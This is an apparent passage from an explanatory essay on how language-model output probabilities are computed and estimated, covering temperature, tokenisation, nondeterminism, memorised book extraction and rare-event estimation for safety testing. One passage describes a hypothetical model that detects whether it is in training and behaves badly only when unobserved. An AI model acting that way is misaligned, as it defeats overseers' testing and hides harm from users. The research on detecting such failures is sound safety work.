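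This can't explain errors for common answers. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (February 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 work, found such errors in a larger model, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model assigned an average probability of only about 0.25 to answers that three quarters of people gave. It did reasonably well on average for the rarest answers and for those that everyone gave. Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with people's answers, the highest of any model tested. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only words that people had given did not remove the mismatch.

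The paper suggests that people may not choose words simply in proportion to how strongly they come to mind. If many participants write down their best guess, cloze probabilities will exaggerate the common answers, and a model could give those answers lower probabilities even if it had the right distribution for ordinary text. One answer per person is not enough to tell how much of the gap this explains.

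The larger Pythia models' probabilities were closer to people's answers than the smaller models' were, but they followed 5-gram scores from Wikipedia less closely. The rank correlation with those scores fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. People's answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the 5-gram scores and almost none with plain word frequency. Counts that partly predict a model's next word are therefore much less useful for predicting a person's.

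### Better predictors of text, worse models of readers

Reading times lead to nearly the opposite conclusion about large models. People read a word faster when they expect it, so researchers use reading times to estimate how predictable each word was to the reader. According to Oh and Linzen, early studies found that models which predicted text better also matched reading times better. From about 2022, studies of larger models found that, beyond a certain point, a model's probabilities matched reading times less well as its predictions of the text improved.

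Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A model may have learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so it gives that word a high probability where many readers would expect another city or no particular one. An English-speaking child has heard at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. Models can also use every earlier word in the context. When a long passage occurs twice in a text, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, but people predict them much less accurately.

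Most of this evidence is correlational, and Oh and Linzen call it preliminary. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides memory. But several experiments support the same conclusion, finding that limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its match with reading times.

Larger models can predict cloze answers better but reading times worse because the two measure different things. A participant in a cloze test has time to think about what makes sense, while a reader spends a fraction of a second on each word. So "the probability of the next word" may not be a single number, even for one person and one sentence.

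### Using a model's probability in place of a person's

Whether a model can stand in for people depends on the question. A model is likely to give a better estimate than a person would of how often a phrase continues in a certain way in web text. It may be less suited to estimating what a particular reader expects or what a particular speaker will say, because it may draw on facts that person doesn't know and have no information about that person.

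Judging who wrote a text is a case where the difference matters. Suppose an examiner wonders whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay of 300 words. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the student wrote it = prior odds × p(essay | student) / p(essay | chatbot)

The examiner could in principle calculate the probability that the chatbot would write this essay, if they knew the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. But no method gives the probability that this student would write it. Using a base model's probability instead would introduce that model's errors. If the base model gave each word on average 10% less probability than the student would, its probability for the 300-word essay would be too low by a factor of (1/0.9)^300, or about 50 trillion.

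A more practical approach is to use the model's probability only as a score. The examiner would collect essays known to be written by students and others produced by a chatbot, score them all with the same model, and look for a threshold that separates the two groups. The score doesn't have to equal anyone's probability of writing the essay, but the error rate measured this way applies only to writers and texts like those in the collection. For example, models have probably memorised famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, so a rule that treats every highly predictable text as machine-written could attribute the Declaration to a chatbot. The rule could make the same mistake with a student who writes in stock phrases, and the examiner wouldn't discover this by testing it only on essays by more original students.

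## Calculating the probability of one model output

A student's essay has no probability that anyone can look up, but a chatbot's does. A shorter text makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to repair a ten-year-old washing machine or buy a new one, and it writes a reply of 200 tokens that recommends repairing it. (All the figures for this example are invented.)

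### Adding up the log-probabilities

The reply's log-probability is, by the chain rule, the sum of the log-probabilities of its 200 tokens. If the token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8, the sum is 200 × ln 0.8 = −44.6, so the reply's probability is e^−44.6, or about 4 × 10^−20. A program that drew a billion replies per second would produce this exact reply about once every 760 years.

Software can calculate the probability of a reply without sampling until that reply appears. It runs the question and the finished reply through the model once and reads off the probability of each token in the reply. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this method to calculate the probabilities of book passages.

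Even a typical reply of this length is extremely unlikely to be produced word for word, so a probability of 4 × 10^−20 doesn't mean the reply was surprising. The probability is informative only when compared with another probability.

Length matters most in such comparisons. The first half of the reply has a probability of about 2 × 10^−10, five billion times that of the whole, but it is no more typical of the model. It is therefore better to compare texts of the same length, or to use the average log-probability per token. If most 200-token replies to this question have log-probabilities between −35 and −55, then −44.6 is ordinary, while −90 would suggest something unusual had happened.

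One can also compare the probability of the same reply in two contexts. Suppose its log-probability falls from −44.6 to −50.6 when the user mentions that the machine leaks. The reply is then e^6, or about 400, times less probable. Mentioning the leak therefore makes a considerable difference, even though the reply's probability is tiny in both contexts.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

So far the calculation assumes that the program draws tokens from the model's own probabilities. Operators often adjust these first. The most common setting, temperature, divides every token's score by a number T before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

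p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula squares them at a temperature of 0.5, which gives 0.81 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.82, gives about 0.988 and 0.012. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25. The formula doesn't work for a temperature of 0, which by convention means that the program always takes the most probable token.

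Over a whole reply, these changes multiply. Suppose 60 of the 200 tokens in the washing-machine reply are certain, and at each of the other 140 positions the model has a likely option with probability 0.9 and an unlikely one with probability 0.1. A typical reply then uses the unlikely option 14 times, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.8, as before. The table compares this typical reply with the reply that uses the likely option every time.

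| Temperature | Reply with 14 unlikely tokens | Reply with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^−20 | 4 × 10^−7 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10^−28 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Halving the temperature makes the first reply 50 million times less probable, while the second reply's probability rises from about one in 2.5 million to nearly one in five. Someone who knew the model and the question exactly, but not the temperature, could not tell how predictable the output was.

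Other settings remove tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, as described earlier, keeps the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share. Both then rescale what is left. Suppose that at one point in the reply the model gives "repair" a probability of 0.6, "replace" 0.25, "fix" 0.1 and "mend" 0.04, with 0.01 for everything else:

| Token | No cut-off | Top-p of 0.9 | Top-k of 2 |
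|---|---|---|---|
| repair | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| replace | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| fix | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| mend | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

With either of these settings, a reply that uses "mend" at this point is impossible, however probable its other 199 tokens are.

### Several token sequences for one text

Readers see characters rather than tokens, and different token sequences can produce the same characters. A vocabulary might contain "repair" as one token and also "rep" and "air". Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, define the probability of a text as a sum over all of them:

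p(text) = Σ p(token sequence), over all token sequences that spell the text

A tokeniser, the program that converts text into tokens, splits a given text the same way every time. In most models, this standard split is the only one that occurs in the training data, but the model still gives every other split some probability. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" with the vocabulary of Llama 2, and more than 10^267 ways to split the abstract of their own paper. They prove that calculating the sum of the probabilities of all a text's splits is #P-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

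In practice, using only the standard split is nearly always enough. Geh and colleagues estimated the full sum by sampling different splits and found no text for which the sum was meaningfully higher than the probability of the standard split. Some single words were exceptions. For "tongueless", Google's Gemma model gave "tongue" + "less" 51.8% of the probability and the standard split 47.4%. For "Hypnopaturist", the standard split had only 0.04% of the probability and another split had 99.5%.

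*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) found that ignoring the other splits changes a text's log-probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more if the text has many long, complex words. For the washing-machine reply, 0.5% of 44.6 is 0.22, so the true probability would be at most 1.25 times the calculated one, a tiny difference compared with the effect of temperature.

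Vieira and colleagues consider the other splits a model error, since no amount of training text would contain them, and propose ways to exclude these splits during generation. If standard splits hold a share Z of the model's probability, excluding the rest and rescaling multiplies the probability of every standard sequence by 1/Z. This can only bring the model closer to the true distribution, and it improved predictions of new text for several models.

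### Identical requests at temperature zero

At a temperature of 0, one reply should have a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) tested this with a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The lab sent the model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

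All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Other differences followed.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1230 and rounds 1238 to 1240.

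Thinking Machines Lab found that the order varies during text generation because batch sizes vary, not because a chip's processors finish their work at unpredictable times, as many people assume. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches, and the software divides up its additions differently for batches of different sizes. The same batch always gives the same result, but users don't know how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

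Rounding errors usually change the next-token probabilities very little. At a temperature of 1, a change from 0.4001 to 0.3999 hardly matters. At a temperature of 0, the program always writes the most probable token, so the same change can make it write a different one if it moves that token to second place. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the reply may differ too. For the washing-machine question, if "repair" and "replace" were nearly tied, a rounding error could reverse the advice.

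Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The experiment used one model and one prompt, so the figure of 80 does not generalize. But the same problem affects any server that lacks such a fix and processes requests in batches of varying size.

The fix slows generation. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later version for SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version also lets users set a seed, the starting number for the random number generator, for each request. The same request with the same seed then gives the same reply, even at temperatures above 0. Fixing the seed makes a reply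 repeatable but doesn't change its probability over all the seeds someone might have chosen, which for the washing-machine reply would still be about 4 × 10^−20.

### What a user needs to know

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can do the whole calculation. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models, all downloadable. A user of a commercial chatbot may see only the reply, since the provider can withhold the log-probabilities, the sampling settings, the system prompt and the model's reasoning.

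A hidden system prompt is part of the context, so a user who can't see it doesn't know which conditional probability to calculate. Suppose the washing-machine chatbot belongs to a shop, and its system prompt includes an instruction to mention the shop's repair service. The reply might have a log-probability of −44.6 with this instruction and −60 without it. A user who had the model but didn't know about the instruction would underestimate the reply's probability by a factor of about five million.

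Users without any of this information can still send the same question many times and count the replies. This may tell them how often the chatbot recommends a repair, but it will almost never give them the probability of an exact 200-token text, because they won't see the same text twice unless the probabilities are very concentrated.

### From one text to an answer

The user with the broken washing machine cares about the advice rather than its exact wording. The probability of the advice is the sum over all texts that express it, as in Wagner and Abend's example of the capital of France. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that the chatbot can write only four replies:

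| Reply | Advice | Probability at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new one. | replace | 0.4 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Repair it. | repair | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| I'd have it repaired. | repair | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Get someone to fix it. | repair | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the chatbot recommends a repair 60% of the time, but the most probable single text recommends a new machine. The 60% is split among three wordings of the repair advice, so each is less probable than the only wording of the advice to buy a new machine.

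The temperature columns assume that each reply starts with a different token and that the rest of it is then certain. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of the repair advice from 60% to 43%, and at 0 the chatbot never gives it. So temperature can change which advice is more common, even though it never changes which token is most probable at any step. A test at temperature 0 shows the text the model produces by taking the most probable token each time, which may not be the answer it gives most often in normal use.

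Nobody could list every 200-token reply that recommends a repair, so researchers can't calculate the total probability of those replies exactly. But they can easily estimate it by sampling. If 60 of 100 sampled replies recommend a repair, the true probability is probably between 50% and 70%. When an answer is very rare, counting becomes impractical and researchers need other sampling methods. They can calculate the probability of one exact long reply, although they will hardly ever observe that reply in a sample.

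### Adding up over hidden reasoning

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning text r, and its answer then depends on what r contains. The probability of the answer is therefore

P(answer) = Σ P(r) × P(answer | r), where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text r

Suppose the chatbot's reasoning about the washing machine reaches one of two conclusions:

| Conclusion of the reasoning | Probability | Probability of repair advice afterwards |
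|---|---|---|
| The spare part is cheap | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The machine won't last much longer | 0.4 | 0.15 |

The probability of repair advice is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. Someone who looked at a single reasoning text would conclude that the probability was either 0.9 or 0.15. Each row represents an enormous number of texts, so a real calculation would have far too many terms. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) say in *Thought Branches* that fully specifying the distribution over reasoning texts is intractable. They instead keep part of a reasoning text and have the model rewrite the rest many times.

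Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, used such sampling to follow the probabilities of different answers as the reasoning progressed. They tested sixteen downloadable models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. At selected points in a reasoning text, they sampled independent continuations and counted the final answers. In one case, most continuations sampled early in the reasoning ended in the answer 12, while most sampled at later points ended in 18.

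The researchers also calculated the effective number of answers at each point in the reasoning. Its average over the reasoning varied about twice as much within a single model's results on one test (a standard deviation of 1.09) as it did between models (0.53). Knowing which model wrote a reasoning text therefore tells us little about how many answers were still possible along the way. Chance can also affect the final answer, since some incorrect answers followed reasoning that had made the correct answer the most probable one.

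In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five downloadable models reason about multiple-choice questions, cut each reasoning text off at every tenth of its length, and made the model answer immediately. They could then read the probability of each answer letter directly from the next-token distribution.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the models' accuracy was between 31% and 42% with no reasoning and between 49% and 73% with their full reasoning. On 7% to 11% of these questions, however, a model would have answered correctly without reasoning but was wrong after it. The content of the reasoning mattered much more than its length. When the researchers replaced it with equally long reasoning about a different question, accuracy on their two tests ranged from 18 percentage points lower to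 3 points higher than with no reasoning.

Forcing an answer and sampling a continuation can give different probabilities at the same point in the reasoning. Halfway through its reasoning about the washing machine, the chatbot might recommend buying a new one 70% of the time if it had to answer at once. If it continued reasoning, it might find that the part was cheap and recommend a repair 60% of the time. Only the second figure is the probability of the advice the user will get.

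Forcing an answer can also distort the measurement. One of the Qwen3 models often ended its reasoning by putting its answer in a box with a mathematical formatting command. When Ballon and colleagues then asked it for a single letter, it tended to give "A", and its accuracy was much lower than when they left out the last tenth of its reasoning.

Hidden reasoning also complicates the first calculation in this section, because the probability of the exact visible reply now has to be summed over possible reasoning texts too. A researcher can sample some reasoning texts, calculate the probability of the reply after each and take the average. But a few rare reasoning texts may account for nearly all of the sum. Suppose that one reasoning text in a thousand contains a draft of the washing-machine reply, which the model then copies word for word half of the time. These cases alone contribute 0.0005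 to the reply's probability. A researcher who samples 100 reasoning texts has a 90% chance of seeing no such draft, and might then estimate the probability at around 10^−20.

### Tools and other people

If the chatbot can look up the price of the spare part, its advice also depends on what a shop's website returns. A record of the conversation now contains text that the model didn't write, and the model's probabilities don't cover that text:

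P(whole record) = P(model's text, given everything before it) × P(results from outside, given everything before them)

Each factor is a product over all the steps of the conversation. The first factor can be calculated as before. The second depends on the shop's stock, the state of its server and the time of day, and no language model computes it.

Suppose the part is in stock on 80% of days, and the chatbot recommends a repair with probability 0.7 when it is in stock and 0.2 when it isn't. The overall probability of recommending a repair is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the manufacturer stops making the part, the probability falls to 0.2, although the model, its settings and the question haven't changed. The chatbot may also ask how old the machine is or how much the user can spend, and its advice then depends on an answer whose probability nobody can calculate. A tester can write the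 user's replies in advance and record the website's results, but the measured probability then applies only to those replies and results.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the results of tool-using systems vary between runs. They tested three models, each with two different programs that give a model access to tools, at two temperatures. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times on 500 programming tasks, producing 60,000 records. Each task was to fix a reported problem in existing software.

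The best and worst of the ten runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. The researchers attribute the variation at temperature 0 to the software that runs the models and to the environment, such as how and when tools respond. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

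One configuration solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. Some tasks must therefore have a success probability close to 1 and others close to 0, so the average score is a poor estimate of the probability for any particular task.

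### Memorised passages

Some long texts have a high probability, even word for word, because the model has memorised them. If each token had a probability of 0.8, the average for the washing-machine reply, a 50-token passage would have a probability of about 1 in 70,000. Cooper and colleagues found much higher probabilities for parts of some books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, at a temperature of 1 and with a top-k of 40. They repeated this every ten characters throughout the book.

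The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that reach a given probability. Both models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 (65B) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 (65B) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |

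A 50-token passage with a probability of 50% has an average probability of 0.986 per token. As a check, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in the novel had a probability above 10^−15, which corresponds to an average of about 0.5 per token over 50 tokens.

Llama 3.1 had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers could recover almost the entire book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at each step and drops the rest. Since the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, their software added the next chapter heading. The remaining differences between the output and the book were mostly in formatting.

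Knowing that a book was in the training text isn't enough to predict how much of it a model has memorised. Models had memorised almost nothing of most of the 200 books the researchers tested. Famous quotations were an exception, and several companies' models had memorised the same ones, probably because they appear on many web pages, as licences and templates do. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the two Llama models differ greatly in how much of the same book they memorised. The newer one was trained on much more text, and Cooper and colleagues point to choices in training as an important influence.

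Even for memorised text, the probability of one exact sequence can understate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage almost word for word. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) examined a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 continues word for word with a probability of 14.3%. The continuation that takes the most probable token at every step differs slightly from the book and has a probability of 14.8%. A third version has a probability of 6.7%, which brings the total for the three to 35.8%. The researchers then added up the probabilities of all the versions they had found within five token changes of the original. The total was at least 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

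The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had zero probability of producing 1,289 passages from the novel exactly, because at least one token in each was not among the 40 most probable. When near-copies were counted, each of these passages had a probability of at least 0.1%, and one had a probability of 86%. Often the only difference was a space next to a punctuation mark. In another passage, the model added a space after the dash in "money—that", and the near-copies had a total probability of 78%.

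## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Cooper and colleagues could add up the near-copies of a passage because they knew which text to look for. A behaviour such as insulting the user can take countless forms, so a tester has to sample replies and count the insults. If insults are rare, this takes an impractical number of samples.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester asks the washing-machine chatbot the same question 10,000 times and gets no insult. If the probability of an insult were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% for p = 0.0003. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000, or about 3/n after n runs without an insult. The true probability may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion similar queries would produce about 300,000 insults. To lower the bound to one in a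 billion, the tester would need about three billion runs without an insult.

A handful of cases gives only a rough estimate. Ten insults in 10,000 runs are compatible with a true probability from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. If the true probability is one in 100,000, a million runs will produce about ten cases, and the estimate will typically be off by about a third. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also say that estimating such a probability may take around a million samples. They cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur 2,500 times a day.

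This section is about estimating the probability that a model produces a given behaviour. That probability can differ from how often the behaviour occurs in text. For example, LeBrun and colleagues' models underestimated the probability of rare sentences.

### Rare prompts and rare replies

A chatbot that samples its replies might insult about one user in a million for either of two reasons. One question in a million might always trigger an insult, in which case someone who asks any other question 10,000 times will never see one. Or every question might lead to an insult in one reply in a million. Someone who tries millions of questions at temperature 0 will then never see one, because the program always picks the most probable token.

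Researchers often study one source of chance at a time. With a fixed prompt and random outputs, they want Wagner and Abend's sum over all outputs that count as the behaviour. With random prompts and a fixed rule for choosing the output, such as temperature 0, each prompt has only one possible output. They then want to know

P(behaviour) = Σ p(prompt), over all prompts whose output counts as the behaviour

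This sum also requires a probability for each prompt, so somebody has to decide which prompts to expect.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate either sum. Instead of sampling from the original distribution p, a researcher samples from a second distribution q, called the proposal, in which the behaviour is more common. Each case then counts for less, to make up for its being more common:

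P(behaviour) ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i), where x_1, …, x_k are samples from q

Here h(x) is 1 if x shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and p(x)/q(x) is the sample's weight. The formula is correct on average because the chance of drawing x from q, multiplied by the weight of x, is p(x). It requires that q can produce every case of the behaviour that p can.

Suppose the washing-machine chatbot has only two insulting replies, with a total probability of 0.0001. The table compares two proposals, with invented numbers.

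| Reply | Chatbot | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the user's thrift | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Swears at the user | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |

A thousand samples from the good proposal contain about 500 insults, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is close to 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001. A thousand plain samples would have only a 10% chance of containing any insults.

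The poor proposal also produces about 500 insults, but they are nearly always the mocking kind. The estimate is then 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In about one experiment in a hundred, the swearing reply turns up once, and its weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.008, 80 times the true value. The average over many experiments is still correct. But a researcher who repeats the experiment a few times will probably get about 0.00002 every time and take the agreement as a sign that the estimate is reliable.

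Weights also become harder to control as texts get longer, because a reply's weight is a product over its tokens. If the proposal gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the original model does, the reply's weight differs from 1 by a factor of 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A good proposal therefore has to make the behaviour common while otherwise staying close to the original model.

### Random prompts and a single token

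Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, kept the setting deliberately simple. They gave random prompts to transformers with one, two or four layers at temperature 0, and the rare event was a particular token being the model's next output. They drew each prompt's tokens independently, so the prompts were eight kinds of near-gibberish, such as strings of unrelated English words or fragments of Python code. Importance sampling requires the exact probability of a prompt, which is easy to calculate when the tokens are independent.

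To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) prompts of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per kind, with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and gave each estimation method about 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually never produce the target token. The rarest targets appear only about four times even in 4.3 billion runs, so their "true" probabilities are also rough.

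Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for prompts that trigger the target. One raises the probability of each prompt token according to how much it increases the target's score on average. It treats every position separately, so it can miss prompts that work only because of a combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end. The other can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring prompts that give the target a high score.

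Their other two methods, called activation extrapolation, don't need a prompt that triggers the target. They record the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and estimate how often it would reach the levels that produce the target. The simpler method measures the gap between the target's score and the highest score on each prompt, fits a normal curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate how often the target would score highest.

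The more elaborate version splits the activity just before the output into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. Suppose a model writes the target only if two independent quantities are both high, and each is high for one prompt in 1,000. The target then has a probability of one in a million, and a sample of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including a prompt that produces it. But the sample contains about ten prompts where the first quantity is high and ten where the second is. Pairing the first quantity from each prompt with the second from every prompt gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 have both high, so the estimate is one in a million. Recombining would not help if only one of the quantities mattered.

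The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, the exponential of the root mean squared error in log-probability. A factor of 5 means that estimates are typically five times too high or too low. The bottom row gives the error from guessing the single best probability for every target. Plain sampling can do only about as well as this here.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
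| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Activation extrapolation, normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Same guess for every target | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |

Importance sampling did best on average, though the results varied considerably between kinds of prompt. Treating tokens separately worked less well in the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Recombining parts also worked less well in the larger models. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples for it, its error fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the assumption that the two parts are independent, because more samples would have removed the other sources of error. Their procedure guarantees only that the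 parts are uncorrelated, so they can still depend on each other.

### Estimates that don't require finding a failure

Wu and Hilton still favour activation extrapolation in the long run, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their extreme example is a model that computes a hash, like the hashes in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Finding an input that gives a particular 256-bit hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2^256, because the hash function's outputs behave like random numbers.

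*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, describes a more practical case. A model might look for signs that it is in training and behave badly only when it finds none. A tester may be unable to write a prompt that convinces such a model that it is no longer in training. But the tester might be able to define a distribution of prompts broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every prompt the model could receive in use, and then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on prompts from that distribution.

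The researchers also hope to make models safer by training them to lower the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. Training with an estimate based on the model's internal activity could reduce failures for which nobody has found a prompt.

These methods are not close to practical use. Real prompts aren't strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it. The reported errors also make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they are. The methods sometimes gave an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that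 someone testing a real model wouldn't have those true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu worked in the same setting and found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets, while recombining parts tended to overestimate. They propose a method that splits a rare event into stages. If there are six stages and a tenth of the cases that reach each stage pass it, the event has a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million, but passing any one stage is common enough to measure. At every stage, the method keeps the examples of internal activity closest to producing the target and makes slightly varied copies of them. The copies have to look like activity the model could really have, so the method relies on a fitted description of normal activity, and any error in that description carries over into the estimate.

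Which method did better depended on how they scored the errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than recombining parts in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted as much worse, recombining parts could do better because it tended to overestimate. Testers may prefer that bias if they worry more about missing a catastrophe than about investigating false alarms.

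### From a small test to a large deployment

In ordinary use, both the prompts and the replies vary. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure the probability that each query in a small test set produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Even if no query has produced the behaviour yet, some are more likely to than others, and the researchers use the highest probabilities to forecast what a much larger set would contain.

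Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c × ln n + d

for some constants c and d. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a partial reason for this form. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three distributions, and the straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The theory doesn't determine which of the three applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws for training loss, so the assumption has to prove itself in tests.

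The formula means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 0.75 and that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8. The exponent then shrinks by a quarter at each step:

| One query in | has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 |
| 1,000 | 10^−6 |
| 10,000 | 10^−4.5, or 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400 |

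A tester with 1,000 queries could measure the values in the first two rows and forecast the others. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For one kind of forecast, they simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities in the test set, whereas the researchers' method fits a line to the highest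 ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If both figures refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The straight line's estimate was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. No method could be exact, because the highest value depends partly on which queries happen to be in the set.

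The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000, or over 99%.

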